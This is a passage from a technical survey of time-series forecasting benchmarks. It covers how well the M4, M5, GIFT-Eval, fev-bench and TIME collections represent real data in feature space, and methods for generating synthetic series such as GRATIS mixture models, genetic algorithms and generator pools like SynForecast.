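The M3 and M4 collections lack intermittent series, which have zeros scattered among the positive values and which many companies forecast every day. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, compared the two collections with six competitions on Kaggle, a website where companies post prediction problems with their own data. The last column gives the share of series with some intermittency.

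| Competition | What each series records | Series | Share with intermittency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart Store Sales | weekly dollar sales of a department | 3,331 | about 16% |
| Walmart Stormy Weather | daily unit sales of a product in a store | 255 | over 98% |
| Rossmann | daily dollar sales of a store | 1,115 | over 98% |
| Wikipedia | daily views of a page | about 145,000 | about 26% |
| Corporación Favorita | daily unit sales of a product in a store | about 210,000 | over 98% |
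| Recruit Restaurant | daily visits to a restaurant | 821 | over 98% |

Bojer and Meldgaard took the six features of the 2017 instance-space paper, dropped the seasonal period and projected the other five with principal component analysis. Series of total store sales, total department sales and restaurant visits were most concentrated in the same region of the map. These series had weaker trends, lower first-order autocorrelation and higher entropy than most M4 series. Sales of single products in single stores had very high entropy and little trend. Wikipedia page views had much stronger trends and higher autocorrelation than the product sales. Bojer and Meldgaard concluded that M3 and M4 cover a significant part of the space but need more series with high entropy and intermittency.

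They attribute part of the difference to M4's selection rules. The organizers excluded intermittent series and series with missing values, and they required more than three full seasonal cycles, or 80 observations for weekly data. The gap is therefore partly deliberate, and collecting more series under the same rules would not close it.

The shares above 98% overstate the proportion of slow-selling products in the Kaggle data. Bojer and Meldgaard filled missing days with zeros and counted any degree of intermittency. A whole Rossmann drugstore rarely sells nothing on a day when it is open, so most of its zeros are probably days when it was closed, which a forecaster knows in advance. The filled-in zeros also affect the features, and therefore the positions on the map.

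A series' position in the feature space also depends on its assumed seasonal period. M4's organizers gave daily and weekly series a period of 1, which leaves strength of seasonality undefined. Bojer and Meldgaard instead used 7 for daily series and 52 for weekly series. Changing the period from 1 to 7 changes the position of a daily series with a strong weekly cycle, even though the data are the same.

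In *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?*, Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues (2020) used M4 as a stand-in for the real world and compared its properties with those of older benchmark collections. They concluded that many of the older collections may deviate from reality. M4 is far larger than M3, but its rules still exclude some kinds of series. An older collection could therefore match M4 closely and still contain nothing like the product sales series on Kaggle.

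### The same regions with different crowding

M5 did include intermittent series. It contains 30,490 series of daily unit sales, one for each product in each of ten Walmart stores. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (Theodorou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines whether M5's results could apply to other grocers by comparing its series with 174,654 from Corporación Favorita in Ecuador and 7,248 from a Greek supermarket chain. The Greek data run into the first COVID-19 lockdown.

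They calculated 836 features on each of the daily, weekly and monthly totals, kept 42 of the resulting 2,508, and drew a t-SNE map divided into a 30-by-30 grid. They measured miscoverage, the share of all 900 cells that one set occupies and the other does not, and the uncovered share, the fraction of a set's series that lie in cells where the other set has none.

| Series of | Compared with | Miscoverage | Uncovered share |
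|---|---|---|---|
| Favorita | M5 | 5.56% | 2.48% |
| Greek chain | M5 | 0.67% | 0.37% |
| M5 | Favorita | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| M5 | Greek chain | 18.78% | 14.70% |
| Favorita | Greek chain | 23.56% | 24.23% |
| Greek chain | Favorita | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The first two rows matter most here. M5 has no series in 50 cells that Favorita occupies, and those cells contain about 4,300 Favorita series. M5 misses only six cells that the Greek chain occupies. Theodorou and colleagues concluded that the discrepancies are small and that M5's findings can be relevant to various retailers. The large figures for the Greek chain are probably due at least partly to its small number of series, which cannot fill as many cells.

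These measures treat a cell as covered if it contains even one series, as Theodorou and colleagues acknowledge, so they can detect empty regions but not crowded ones. Crowding differs a great deal between the three retailers. The researchers also sorted the series into four types by how often a product sells and how much the quantity varies: smooth (frequent sales of steady size), erratic (frequent sales of varying size), intermittent (long gaps between sales of steady size) and lumpy (long gaps between sales of varying size).

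| | Intermittent | Lumpy | Erratic | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 73% | 17% | 3% | 7% |
| Greek chain | 30% | 42% | 18% | 11% |
| Favorita | 25% | 31% | 21% | 23% |

M5 and Favorita occupy nearly the same cells, but about 48% of M5's series would have to change class to match Favorita's mix. A plain average over M5 mainly measures accuracy on intermittent products, which make up a quarter of Favorita's series. A method that wins on M5 by forecasting intermittent products well could lose on Favorita.

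The choice of features may also make the retailers look more alike than they are. Of the 42 features, 24 are single coefficients from a Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves. Half of those are angles, which record when a wave peaks. These angles are close to random in irregular sales data, so any two sets overlap along them. Theodorou and colleagues weakened this objection by repeating the comparison with eight simpler features at the three time scales, and again saw only small differences. They studied grocers with physical stores, and warn that online retailers or sellers of medicines and electronics may have different sales patterns.

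Near-copies within a collection can also cause crowding. Talagala, Li and Kang (2019) mapped M4 for *FFORMPP*, a method that predicts which forecasting model will have the lowest error on a series, and M4's 4,227 daily series landed in a single spot. They attributed this to the quality of the data, citing earlier work by Ingel and co-authors. Some daily series reuse segments of other series, and some are another series with a constant added. Adding a constant doesn't change the autocorrelation, the entropy, or the strengths of trend and seasonality, so the copy has the same position as the original. The daily series therefore provide less evidence than 4,227 independent series would, because a method that happens to suit an original gains again on every copy.

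Talagala and colleagues also suggested that their features may be too coarse to separate these series. The map may also make the series look more alike than they are. M1 and M3 contain no daily data, so the researchers chose the axes to spread 10,000 generated daily series and then placed the M4 series on them. The two axes keep only 43.4% of the variance in the daily features, so the real series may differ in ways the map leaves out. The researchers did not measure how much each cause contributes, so the tight cluster alone does not show how many of the daily series are near-copies.

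### How current benchmarks choose and describe their data

Pretrained forecasters have prompted a new generation of real benchmarks, which combine many datasets. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, aimed for variety in domain, frequency, forecast horizon and number of variables. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, selected tasks by application domain, following surveys of forecasting practice. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, looked for data that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, from government portals, industrial and academic partners, open repositories and competitions. Shchur and colleagues counted the datasets in all three, treating the same data at two frequencies as two datasets:

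| Domain | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 16 | 26 | 4 |
| Nature | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| Cloud computing | 8 | 20 | 3 |
| Mobility | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Economics | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Health | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Retail | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 55 | 96 | 50 |

The benchmarks overlap with each other and with older collections. Twenty-one of fev-bench's 100 tasks reuse data from GIFT-Eval. Fev-bench also includes M5 and three of the Kaggle competitions that Bojer and Meldgaard mapped, which add the kind of retail data that M4 excluded. GIFT-Eval's economic and financial data consist of M4 minus 26 yearly series.

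How crowded GIFT-Eval is depends on whether one counts series, observations or configurations. Aksu and colleagues report the number of series and observations in each domain. They rank each model on 97 configurations (combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast horizon) and then average the ranks. The last column gives the number of configurations per domain, worked out from the fractions in those averages.

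| Domain in GIFT-Eval | Share of series | Share of observations | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and finance | 69.3% | 16.0% | 6 of 97 |
| Nature | 22.6% | 2.0% | 15 of 97 |
| Sales | 2.6% | 0.4% | 4 of 97 |
| Web and cloud computing | 2.4% | 10.5% | 20 of 97 |
| Energy | 1.4% | 46.9% | 32 of 97 |
| Transport | 0.9% | 24.1% | 15 of 97 |
| Health | 0.7% | 0.1% | 5 of 97 |

M4 would dominate an average over series. The average over configurations gives M4 about 6% of the weight and energy data a third, much of it because the same energy data appear at several horizons. Aksu and colleagues chose this average so that no single dataset would skew the result. The weights still depend on how the benchmark divides its data into tasks and need not match how common each kind of series is.

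Aksu and colleagues describe the data with six features, among them trend, seasonal strength and entropy, and show the mean of each for every domain, frequency and horizon. They take the variation between these means as confirmation that the benchmark is rich and diverse. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives similar averages for the same benchmark, with a mean trend strength of 0.90 for economic and financial series and 0.47 for transport. Means like these don't show which parts of the feature space lack series, because a domain with a mean trend strength of 0.5 may contain only series near 0.5, or equal numbers near 0 and near 1 with none between.

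For the TIME benchmark, Qiao and colleagues calculate seven features for every variable and plot the distribution of each of the first six. They label a variable high on one of these six if it lies above the benchmark's median and low otherwise. The seventh feature, stationarity, is a yes-or-no test of whether the statistical behavior of a series stays stable over time. The seven labels allow 128 combinations, and a user can look up the scores for any of them. But the medians come from TIME itself, so a series whose trend is labeled high there could be labeled low in another collection. The plots also show only one feature at a time, so they don't show which combinations are missing.

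TIME also has a real counterpart to the invented 80/20 example. Non-stationary variables make up 16.6% of the benchmark. Among 12 pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 was the most accurate on the stationary variables, but TimesFM-2.5 beat it on the non-stationary ones. Qiao and colleagues also found that rankings changed when they averaged over variables instead of tasks, and they call the right level of averaging an open question.

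Their quality checks may remove series from a region that was already sparse in M3 and M4. One automatic test flags pure noise for removal. Another flags a variable if its five most frequent values make up most of the observations, which would catch many slow-selling products with daily sales of 0, 1 or 2 units. People review the flags before deleting anything, so the effect on the final collection is uncertain.

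Shchur and colleagues tested how much fev-bench's uneven make-up matters, though they did not describe the benchmark by features. They recalculated the scores of 12 models, first weighting the seven domains equally and then weighting six frequency groups equally. The win rate below is the share of a model's comparisons with other models, over all tasks, that it wins.

| Win rate | Each task equal | Each domain equal | Each frequency group equal |
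|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Toto | 72.5% | 71.8% | 69.1% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 68.8% | 70.6% |
| TFT, a neural network trained on each task | 51.4% | 48.7% | 45.5% |
| Ensemble of statistical models | 45.5% | 47.6% | 52.7% |

The top four models kept their places under all three weighting schemes, and Shchur and colleagues call the rankings nearly identical. But when each frequency group had equal weight, which raises the share of the nine quarterly and yearly tasks from 9% to about 17%, three neighboring pairs swapped places. The largest change was in TFT, which went from 6 points ahead of the statistical ensemble to 7 behind. The order in the middle of the table therefore depends partly on the mix of tasks. The reweighting accounts only for crowding by domain and frequency, and series in the same domain can have very different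 features.

No published study appears to have plotted GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME in the same feature space. Their teams compare them mainly by counts of datasets, domains and frequencies, so nobody knows whether all three leave the same regions empty.

### When clustering matches practice

A collection can cluster in one region because most of the series people forecast in practice lie there. If 80% of the series that companies forecast lie in region A, the plain average in the invented example is right, and weighting the regions equally would lead people who mostly need method X to choose method Y. On this view, an organizer should sample series in proportion to how often they occur in practice, not evenly across the feature space.

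The argument is strongest when the organizer has a particular user in mind. Makridakis and colleagues distinguish specific competitions, such as M5, which can replicate one company's real situation, from generic ones, such as M3 and M4, which mix many domains and frequencies. They also report Hyndman's advice that organizers should define the population they draw their series from. Otherwise, nobody can check whether the crowding in a collection matches the crowding in practice.

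It is hard to decide whose forecasting practice a generic collection should represent. Walmart and Favorita are both large grocers, yet 73% of Walmart's series are intermittent, compared with 25% of Favorita's, so a collection that matches one company's mix misrepresents the other's. Practitioners also objected that M4 had too few weekly, daily and hourly series to reflect their work, and its organizers accepted the criticism.

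The argument also doesn't justify every cluster or gap. M4's exclusion of intermittent series does not reflect practice, because shops do forecast products that sell nothing on most days. Companies also don't forecast copies of the same daily series shifted by a constant.

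## How series are generated to fill the gaps

A researcher can try to fill an empty region of the feature map by adjusting a series until its features fall there, or by generating many varied series and checking which ones do. The first method gives more control but takes more computing time. No generator can produce every kind of series, and some need real data to start from.

### Evolving the observations

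In the 2017 instance-space paper, Kang and colleagues aimed at the gaps directly. They chose target points on the map of M3 and used a genetic algorithm to change the values of a series until its features placed it there. A genetic algorithm is a search method modeled on natural selection, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far. Hyndman and colleagues outlined the procedure in their 2016 talk, and the appendix to GRATIS explains the genetic operations:

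1. Choose a target point on the map, and the length and seasonal period of the new series.
2. Create a starting population of random series, including some that already lie near the target.
3. Compute the features of each series and project them onto the map.
4. Score each series by its fitness, which is minus its distance from the target.
5. Draw survivors at random from the population, with better odds for fitter series (selection).
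6. Join part of one survivor to part of another (crossover), and change some values at random (mutation).
7. Repeat from step 3 until the fitness stops improving.

Suppose the target is the point (2, 1). A series at (1.4, 0.2) is 1 unit away and has fitness −1. A series at (1.7, 0.6) is 0.5 units away and has fitness −0.5, so it is more likely to survive. If two surviving series begin 10, 12, 15, 13 and 20, 18, 17, 21, crossover after the second value produces a series that begins 10, 12, 17, 21. Mutation might then change the 17 to 14. Most such changes move a series away from the target, and selection removes those series.

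The procedure needs a map that stays fixed, which principal component analysis provides. With t-SNE, the target itself would move with each new candidate.

According to MATILDA's *Learning and Model Fitting*, a page on a University of Melbourne website about instance spaces, the researchers filled the M3 map with 10,000 new series. In GRATIS, Kang and colleagues report that the search takes about 22,000 seconds, or six hours, to generate 100 series of 100 values with six features. At that rate, one machine would need about 25 days to generate 10,000 such series. The search treats every observation as a separate unknown, so computing time grows in proportion to the length of the series.

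This method assumes no model, so in principle it can produce any pattern. If no series can occupy the target point, such as one with a strong trend and an entropy near 1, the method only gets as close as it can. It also controls only two coordinates, which are computed from six features, so two evolved series can reach the same target and still differ in seasonality or autocorrelation.

A larger drawback for a forecasting benchmark is that an evolved series has no known generating process, so a researcher can't calculate the lowest achievable error or draw a second series from the same source. The search doesn't require the last values to follow from the earlier ones, except where that helps match the target features. The method also needs a collection of real series, because the M3 data define the map and its gaps.

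Muñoz and Smith-Miles, in *Generating New Space-Filling Test Instances for Continuous Black-Box Optimization*, applied the same idea to test functions for algorithms that search for a function's lowest point. They evolved the formulas of new functions toward target points in the feature space. They could recreate an existing function by targeting its position, and targeting empty regions produced functions with entirely different characteristics. The new set was harder for three leading algorithms.

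They also explain why they evolved problems toward target positions instead of toward large differences between algorithms. Evolving a problem to make algorithm A beat algorithm B by as much as possible exaggerates the strengths of both, and never produces problems on which they perform similarly. They accept that many evolved functions resemble no current real problem, but defend them as preparation for problems that may arise later. Similarly, a time series evolved to fill a gap on the M3 map may be of a kind that nobody will ever need to forecast.

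### Drawing series from random mixture models

Kang and colleagues designed GRATIS to be faster and to give every series a known process. They use mixture autoregressive (MAR) models, which combine several autoregressive rules. To generate the next value, the program picks one of the *K* rules at random, computes that rule's prediction from the past values, and adds normally distributed noise. The probability that the next value is at most *x* is

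$$P(x_t \le x \mid \text{past}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right) \qquad \mu_k = \phi_{k0}+\sum_{i=1}^{p_k}\phi_{ki}\,x_{t-i}$$

Here α*ₖ* is the probability of picking rule *k*, μ*ₖ* is its prediction from the last *pₖ* values, the φ's are the constant and coefficients in that prediction, σ*ₖ* is the standard deviation of its noise, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The mean and variance of the next value are

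$$\text{mean}=\sum_k \alpha_k\mu_k \qquad \text{variance}=\sum_k\alpha_k\sigma_k^2+\sum_k\alpha_k\mu_k^2-\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k\mu_k\Big)^2$$

Take two rules. With probability 0.9, the next value is 0.8 times the last one plus noise with standard deviation 1. With probability 0.1, it is 0.2 times the last one plus noise with standard deviation 3. If the last value was 10, the rules predict 8 and 2. The mean is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4, and the variance is

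$$(0.9\times 1+0.1\times 9)+(0.9\times 64+0.1\times 4)-7.4^2 = 1.8+58-54.76=5.04$$

The 1.8 is the average noise of the two rules, and the remaining 3.24 comes from the distance between their predictions. If the last value had been 20, the rules would predict 16 and 4, and the variance would be 14.76. If it had been 0, the predictions would be the same and the variance would be 1.8. The series is therefore more volatile at high levels. An ordinary autoregressive model has a single rule, so its variance does not depend on the last value.

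The mixture also has a heavier tail. After a value of 10, the next value is negative about 1 time in 40, compared with about 1 in 2,000 under a single normal distribution with mean 7.4 and variance 5.04.

Mixtures can also combine stable and unstable rules. A series explodes if every step multiplies the last value by 1.1. If each step instead has an equal chance of multiplying by 1.1 or 0.3, the average multiplier is 0.7 and the series keeps returning toward zero. To simulate rare extremes, Kang and colleagues suggest mixing two rules with very different means and weights of 0.99 and 0.01, which produces an extreme value about once in 100 steps.

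### The random settings

GRATIS draws new settings for each series. The R package gratis, which implements the method, has different defaults from the paper:

| Setting | GRATIS paper | Default in the package |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 1 to 5, equally likely | the same |
| Weights of the rules | uniform draws from 0 to 1, divided by their sum | uniform draws from 0 to 1 |
| Autoregressive coefficients, seasonal and non-seasonal | normal, with mean 0 and variance 0.5 | uniform over the values that keep a rule stable |
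| Ordinary differencing | once with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 0, 1 or 2 times |
| Seasonal differencing | once with probability 0.4, otherwise none | 0 or 1 time, and at most 2 differences in total |
| Size of the noise | log-normal, with settings 0.1 and 0.1 | uniform from 1 to 5 |
| Length and seasonal period | lengths from M4; periods 1, 4, 12 and 52 | chosen by the user |

Differencing means a rule applies to changes instead of levels. With ordinary differencing, the rule generates the change from one value to the next, and the series wanders or trends. With seasonal differencing, it generates the change from the same season a year earlier, and the seasonal pattern carries over from year to year.

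With the paper's settings, Kang and colleagues generated 20,000 yearly, 20,000 quarterly, 40,000 monthly and 10,000 weekly series. They dropped the first ten seasonal periods of each so that the starting values wouldn't matter. They compare the settings to uninformative priors in Bayesian statistics, which are starting assumptions meant to favor no particular outcome, and say the diversity of the series should not depend on the settings.

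However, the settings favor some kinds of series. Each rule has a 10% chance of having no ordinary differencing, so the chance that no rule in a series has it is 10% with one rule and 1% with two, and averages about 2% across all series. Nearly all the series therefore contain a wandering component, which suits economic data better than, say, daily temperatures. One series in five has a single rule, so it comes from an ordinary autoregressive model of the form that ARIMA methods fit. The standard deviation of the noise also varies little between rules. If 0.1 and 0.1 are the mean and standard deviation of its logarithm, as is usual, 95% of draws lie between 0.91 and 1.34. The worked example's rule with a standard deviation of 3 would almost never occur under the paper's settings, though it is well inside the package's range.

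The paper's coverage figures, discussed in the next section, therefore apply to series generated with the paper's settings, because the package's defaults produce a different set of series.

Setting a seasonal period does not guarantee a visible seasonal pattern either. In an example from the package's documentation, a quarterly model has two rules with seasonal coefficients but no seasonal differencing, and its series show no seasonal pattern when plotted. With a seasonal coefficient of 0.5, if one July is 10 above average, the next is expected to be 5 above, then 2.5 and 1.25, so the pattern fades while new noise arrives. With seasonal differencing, the expected excess stays at 10. Under the paper's settings, about 28% of quarterly, monthly and weekly series have no rule with seasonal differencing.

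### Series with several seasons

Hourly and half-hourly data often have a daily cycle, a weekly cycle and a yearly one. For such data, GRATIS generates one series per seasonal period and adds them with random weights:

$$x_t=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\omega_m x_{F_m,t} \qquad \omega_m=\frac{\gamma_m}{\sum_r\gamma_r}$$

Each γ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. If the draws for a daily and a weekly series are 0.6 and 0.2, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Kang and colleagues used periods of 48 and 336 to imitate the half-hourly electricity demand of the Australian state of Victoria, and presented the simulated series whose features were closest to those of the real data.

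Because the generated series is a sum of independent parts, the size of its daily cycle cannot depend on the yearly one, but real electricity demand often has larger daily peaks in summer, when people use air conditioning. The weights and rules can also leave one cycle too faint to see. The package's example, an hourly series with periods of 24 and 168, has a strong daily cycle and no obvious weekly one.

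### What mixture models leave out

GRATIS needs no real series as input, although the lengths of the generated series came from M4. Its noise is normally distributed, so the probability of a value being exactly zero is zero. The method therefore cannot produce intermittent sales series, which contain many zeros and are also missing from M3 and M4. Kang and colleagues list three possible extensions: models for whole-number data, outside events, and links between several series.

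The models also describe individual real series poorly. When Kang and colleagues fitted a MAR model to each yearly M3 series and used it to forecast, the median MASE was 2.311, slightly worse than the naive forecast's 2.267. They argue that a generator doesn't need to describe any single series well as long as the full set of series it produces is varied enough to show where each forecasting method works.

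### Aiming a mixture model at target features

Randomly chosen settings produce more series in some regions of the feature space than in others. Kang and colleagues suggest three remedies: shifting the settings toward the sparse regions, generating many more series and keeping only those in sparse regions, or searching for a model whose series have the desired features.

For the search, they again use a genetic algorithm, but it changes the model's parameters instead of the observations. The user first sets a target list of feature values, either by choosing them or by computing them from a real series. The algorithm draws a population of parameter sets, simulates one series from each, and computes the features **F** of that series. The fitness is the distance to the target **F̃**, divided by a scaling constant, with a minus sign:

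$$\text{fitness} = -\frac{\lVert \mathbf{F}-\tilde{\mathbf{F}}\rVert}{\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{F}}\rVert}$$

Selection, crossover and mutation then produce the next population of parameter sets, and the algorithm finally keeps the series closest to the target.

The saving comes from having fewer unknowns. A series of 1,000 values has 1,000 unknowns under the 2017 method. A model with two rules, each with a constant and three coefficients, has 10 unknowns (two weights and the eight constants and coefficients), however long the series is.

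Kang and colleagues report that this was about 40 times faster on average than the 2017 method, on a similar task with twice as many features. The individual timings vary widely. With twelve features, 100 quarterly series took 530 seconds at 90 values each and 1,160 seconds at 120 values, 42 and 19 times faster than the 2017 method's 22,000 seconds. Monthly series of 80 values took 1,190 seconds, but those of 200 values took only 349. The targets were also easy, because they were the median feature values of series from the researchers' own generator. A target in an empty region, where a benchmark designer most needs new series, could take much longer.

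Generating random series and keeping those with the wanted features can be faster than targeting those features directly. GRATIS takes about 0.026 seconds to draw a random monthly series of 200 values and about 3.5 seconds to produce a targeted one, so random generation is faster if well over one in 130 series lands in the wanted region, even after allowing for the time to compute their features. Targeting is better for rarer combinations of features.

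Two examples from the package's documentation show how close the search gets. In the first, the targets for series of 60 values were an entropy of 0.5 and first and second autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.8. Three of the resulting series had these values:

| | Entropy | First autocorrelation | Second autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| Series 1 | 0.481 | 0.902 | 0.783 |
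| Series 2 | 0.464 | 0.914 | 0.825 |
| Series 10 | 0.491 | 0.900 | 0.790 |

In the second case, the targets came from a real series, the monthly number of accidental deaths in the US. The generated series also peaked in July and reached its trough in February, but its strength of trend was 0.96 instead of 0.80, and its strength of seasonality was 0.89 instead of 0.94. Its trend is much smoother, because the remainder accounts for only 4% of the variance of trend plus remainder, compared with 20% in the real series.

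Kang and colleagues think this method is useful for companies or researchers with little data, such as the first sales of a new product or records of a rare disease. The real series must be longer than the longest lag used in the features. The method always generates a MAR series, so a series generated to match the features of a slow-selling product will not include the zeros from periods with no sales.

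### Building a series from trend, season and noise

A simpler approach skips the model and joins parts with the desired properties. Bahrpeyma, Roantree and colleagues (2021), in *A Methodology for Validating Diversity in Synthetic Time Series Generation*, generated 53,637 series in this way, without using any real data. They built the trend from a straight line and a wave:

$$T_x=(ax+b)\sin(x)+cx+d$$

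The numbers *c* and *d* set the line, and *a* and *b* set the size of the seasonal wave, which grows over time if *a* is not zero. The wave takes one of four shapes: a sum of two sine waves, a step that switches between two levels, a triangle, or a smoothed pulse at fixed intervals.

For the irregular part, they used three kinds of noise with long memory, meaning that values far apart in time can still be related. The simplest is fractional Gaussian noise, whose autocorrelation between values *k* steps apart is

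$$\rho(k)=\tfrac12\left(|k+1|^{2H}-2|k|^{2H}+|k-1|^{2H}\right)$$

The Hurst exponent *H* sets the strength of the memory, and at *H* = 0.5 the values are unrelated. With *H* = 0.8, the autocorrelation is 0.52 at one step and 0.19 at ten steps. In an autoregressive process with one lag and the same autocorrelation at one step, it would fall to about 0.001 at ten steps. Long-memory noise therefore adds series that a MAR model with a few lags can only approximate. The other two kinds are fractional Brownian motion, whose variance grows over time, and a version in which *H* changes.

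The researchers then joined trend *T*, season *S* and noise *I* in each of the eight possible ways of adding and multiplying them:

| Formula | The seasonal swing grows with | The effect of the noise grows with |
|---|---|---|
| *T* + *S* + *I* | nothing | nothing |
| (*T* + *S*) × *I* | noise | trend and season |
| (*T* + *I*) × *S* | trend and noise | season |
| (*S* + *I*) × *T* | trend | trend |
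| *T* × *S* + *I* | trend | nothing |
| *T* × *I* + *S* | nothing | trend |
| *S* × *I* + *T* | noise | season |
| *T* × *S* × *I* | trend and noise | trend and season |

Suppose a shop's seasonal effect rises from 1 in spring to 2 in summer, while the noise stays at 0.5. When the trend is 10, sales rise by 1 from spring to summer under the first formula and by 10 under the fifth. When the trend is 20, they rise by 1 under the first and 20 under the fifth. Many real sales series behave like the fifth, because as a shop grows, its extra sales in the high season grow too.

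Four seasonal shapes, three kinds of noise and eight formulas give 96 recipes, each with its own random numbers. The components don't depend on past values, so a recipe can't produce thresholds or other feedback. The seasonal shapes are also unnaturally regular. Multiplying by a pulse can leave stretches of zeros between peaks, as in intermittent sales, but the peaks come at fixed intervals, while a slow-selling product sells at irregular times. Bahrpeyma and colleagues do not target particular parts of the feature space, so a researcher has to check afterward whether the recipes fill a given gap.

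### Changing the parts of a real series

In *Feature-driven time series generation*, Kegel and colleagues (2017) build a new version of a given dataset by extracting its features and modifying them. They estimate the trend and season of each series with STL and multiply them by chosen factors, as Kang and colleagues explain in GRATIS.

The invented eight-quarter series from the first section shows why this is so much faster than a genetic algorithm. Its season has a variance of 30, its remainder has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Multiplying the season by a factor *k* gives a strength of seasonality of 30*k*² / (30*k*² + 1). To reduce the strength from 0.97 to 0.5, a researcher solves for *k* and gets about 0.18. The first year changes from 45, 52, 59, 50 to about 49.9, 50.4, 52.5, 53.3. This calculation replaces thousands of trial series, although a new STL decomposition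 of the result may give slightly different parts.

The method can only produce series with additive trend and seasonality. A factor can strengthen an existing seasonal pattern but can't create one, and the remainder keeps the real series' irregularities. Bahrpeyma and colleagues also object that the approach needs example data from the target domain. If a collection had no intermittent series, the altered versions would have none either.

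The researchers later extended the approach to datasets from several domains in *Feature-based comparison and generation of time series* (2018). On a similarity measure they had devised, the generated series resembled the given data more closely than the output of other generators did. High similarity is useful for enlarging a small dataset, but a series meant to fill a gap has to differ from the existing data.

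The same conflict affects other methods that start from real data. Sprangers and colleagues include several in SynForecast. One cuts the remainder of a real series into blocks and reassembles them in random order, and another takes weighted averages of several real series. Generative adversarial networks and other neural networks that imitate a dataset are also trained to match its distribution. All of these methods mainly add series to parts of the feature space where a collection already has some. They can also leak test data if the researcher fits them on a series that includes its holdout.

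### Pools of generators

Most recent generators produce training data for pretrained forecasters, but they can also produce test series. They generate series from randomly drawn settings and need no real series as input. Many use one of two well-known kinds of process.

A Gaussian process draws all the values of a series from one joint normal distribution, and a function called a kernel sets the correlation between any two dates. For monthly data, a periodic kernel can give a correlation of 1 to values 12 months apart, about 0.37 to values three months apart and 0.14 to values six months apart, which produces a yearly cycle. Adding a second kernel adds a pattern such as a trend, and multiplying kernels makes patterns interact. KernelSynth, which generated part of Chronos's training data, combines kernels in these ways. Because the distribution is normal, the spread of the next value never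 depends on the past values, so a Gaussian process can't produce a calm series that turns volatile after a shock, and it can't produce exact zeros. It is also slow for long series because it requires processing a table of correlations between all pairs of dates, about 98 million pairs for a series of 9,919 values.

The other common choice is SARIMA, which extends autoregression with past noise terms, differencing and seasonal lags. *Mix, Don't Pick* (2026) lists the steps for its version, one of eleven generators that each produce series of 1,024 values:

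1. Draw random coefficients for the past values and past noise terms, and accept them only if the process they define is stable. With a single lag, the coefficient must lie between −1 and 1.
2. Simulate the series, with optional seasonal terms.
3. Apply the seasonal differencing, if any, and then the ordinary differencing.
4. Discard the first 500 values and keep the end of the series.

GRATIS doesn't apply a stability check. This matters because its coefficients have a variance of 0.5, so about 16% of them lie outside the range from −1 to 1.

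SarSim0, the simulator in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, adds up several stable SARIMA series to get multiple seasonal patterns. It uses SARIMA partly because SARIMA includes simple exponential smoothing and several versions of the Holt-Winters method, which forecasts level, trend and season, as special cases. In a benchmark, this would unfairly favor those methods. SARIMA with normal noise has a constant spread and no sudden bursts, so a second stage adds random spikes, bursts and changing volatility. The underlying rule is still linear, so SarSim0 does not produce threshold effects or chaotic series like the logistic map, except by accident.

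Other pools combine several kinds of process:

| Pool | What it draws from |
|---|---|
| TimesFM's synthetic series | about three million series from autoregressive processes with past noise terms, seasonal patterns, trends and steps |
| TempoPFN | 14 generators, including Gaussian processes, random processes in continuous time and audio synthesis |
| *Mix, Don't Pick* | 11 generators |
| SynForecast | 32 generators |

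Sprangers and colleagues describe SynForecast in most detail. They sort its generators into five groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 5 | random walk, SARIMA, exponential smoothing, autoregression for whole numbers |
| Stochastic | 13 | processes with jumps, switching regimes, chaotic systems, events that trigger further events |
| Multivariate | 3 | several series that depend on each other |
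| Domain | 7 | intermittent demand, energy load, vital signs, clicks on a website |
| Pretraining | 4 | KernelSynth, a mixture autoregressive generator adapted from GRATIS, two generators used for Chronos-2 |

Of the 28 generators in the first four groups, 19 implement a mechanism from published research, four are textbook constructions and five are simplified simulations of a domain. The pool includes intermittent demand and whole-number series, which GRATIS leaves out. Users can also choose heavier-tailed or skewed noise, and add breaks in level, trend or variance, outliers and missing values. Some defaults need care, such as the height of an added spike, which is ten units. That is very large for a series with values near 1 and negligible for one with values in the thousands.

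Sprangers and colleagues contrast SynForecast with GRATIS. A GRATIS user chooses the features a series should have, while a SynForecast user chooses the mechanisms that produce it. Choosing mechanisms makes it easy to leave out one family of them and see what changes, but the procedure has no step for finding gaps in the feature space. The mix of series also depends on how many versions of each mechanism the designers include. In their experiments, Sprangers and colleagues kept up to 20 series from each of 54 configurations. Three of these configurations were mixture autoregressive, so such series made up about 6% of the set, regardless of how common they are in real data.

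A large pool can therefore still have gaps. Sprangers and colleagues set every periodic generator to a period of 24 and verified the setting, but their hourly series still lacked daily cycles. One configuration, a simulated sensor, produced invalid values in nearly every series, so it contributed almost nothing. The three mixture autoregressive configurations had no seasonality.

Anyone who publishes a benchmark from such a pool should also publish the series themselves, or at least the exact software versions. Sprangers and colleagues designed SynForecast to generate the same series from the same seed and settings, regardless of how many processors share the work, but they do not guarantee this across software versions. KernelSynth's output can change slightly with the number of computing threads.

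## Measuring how much of the real data a generated set covers

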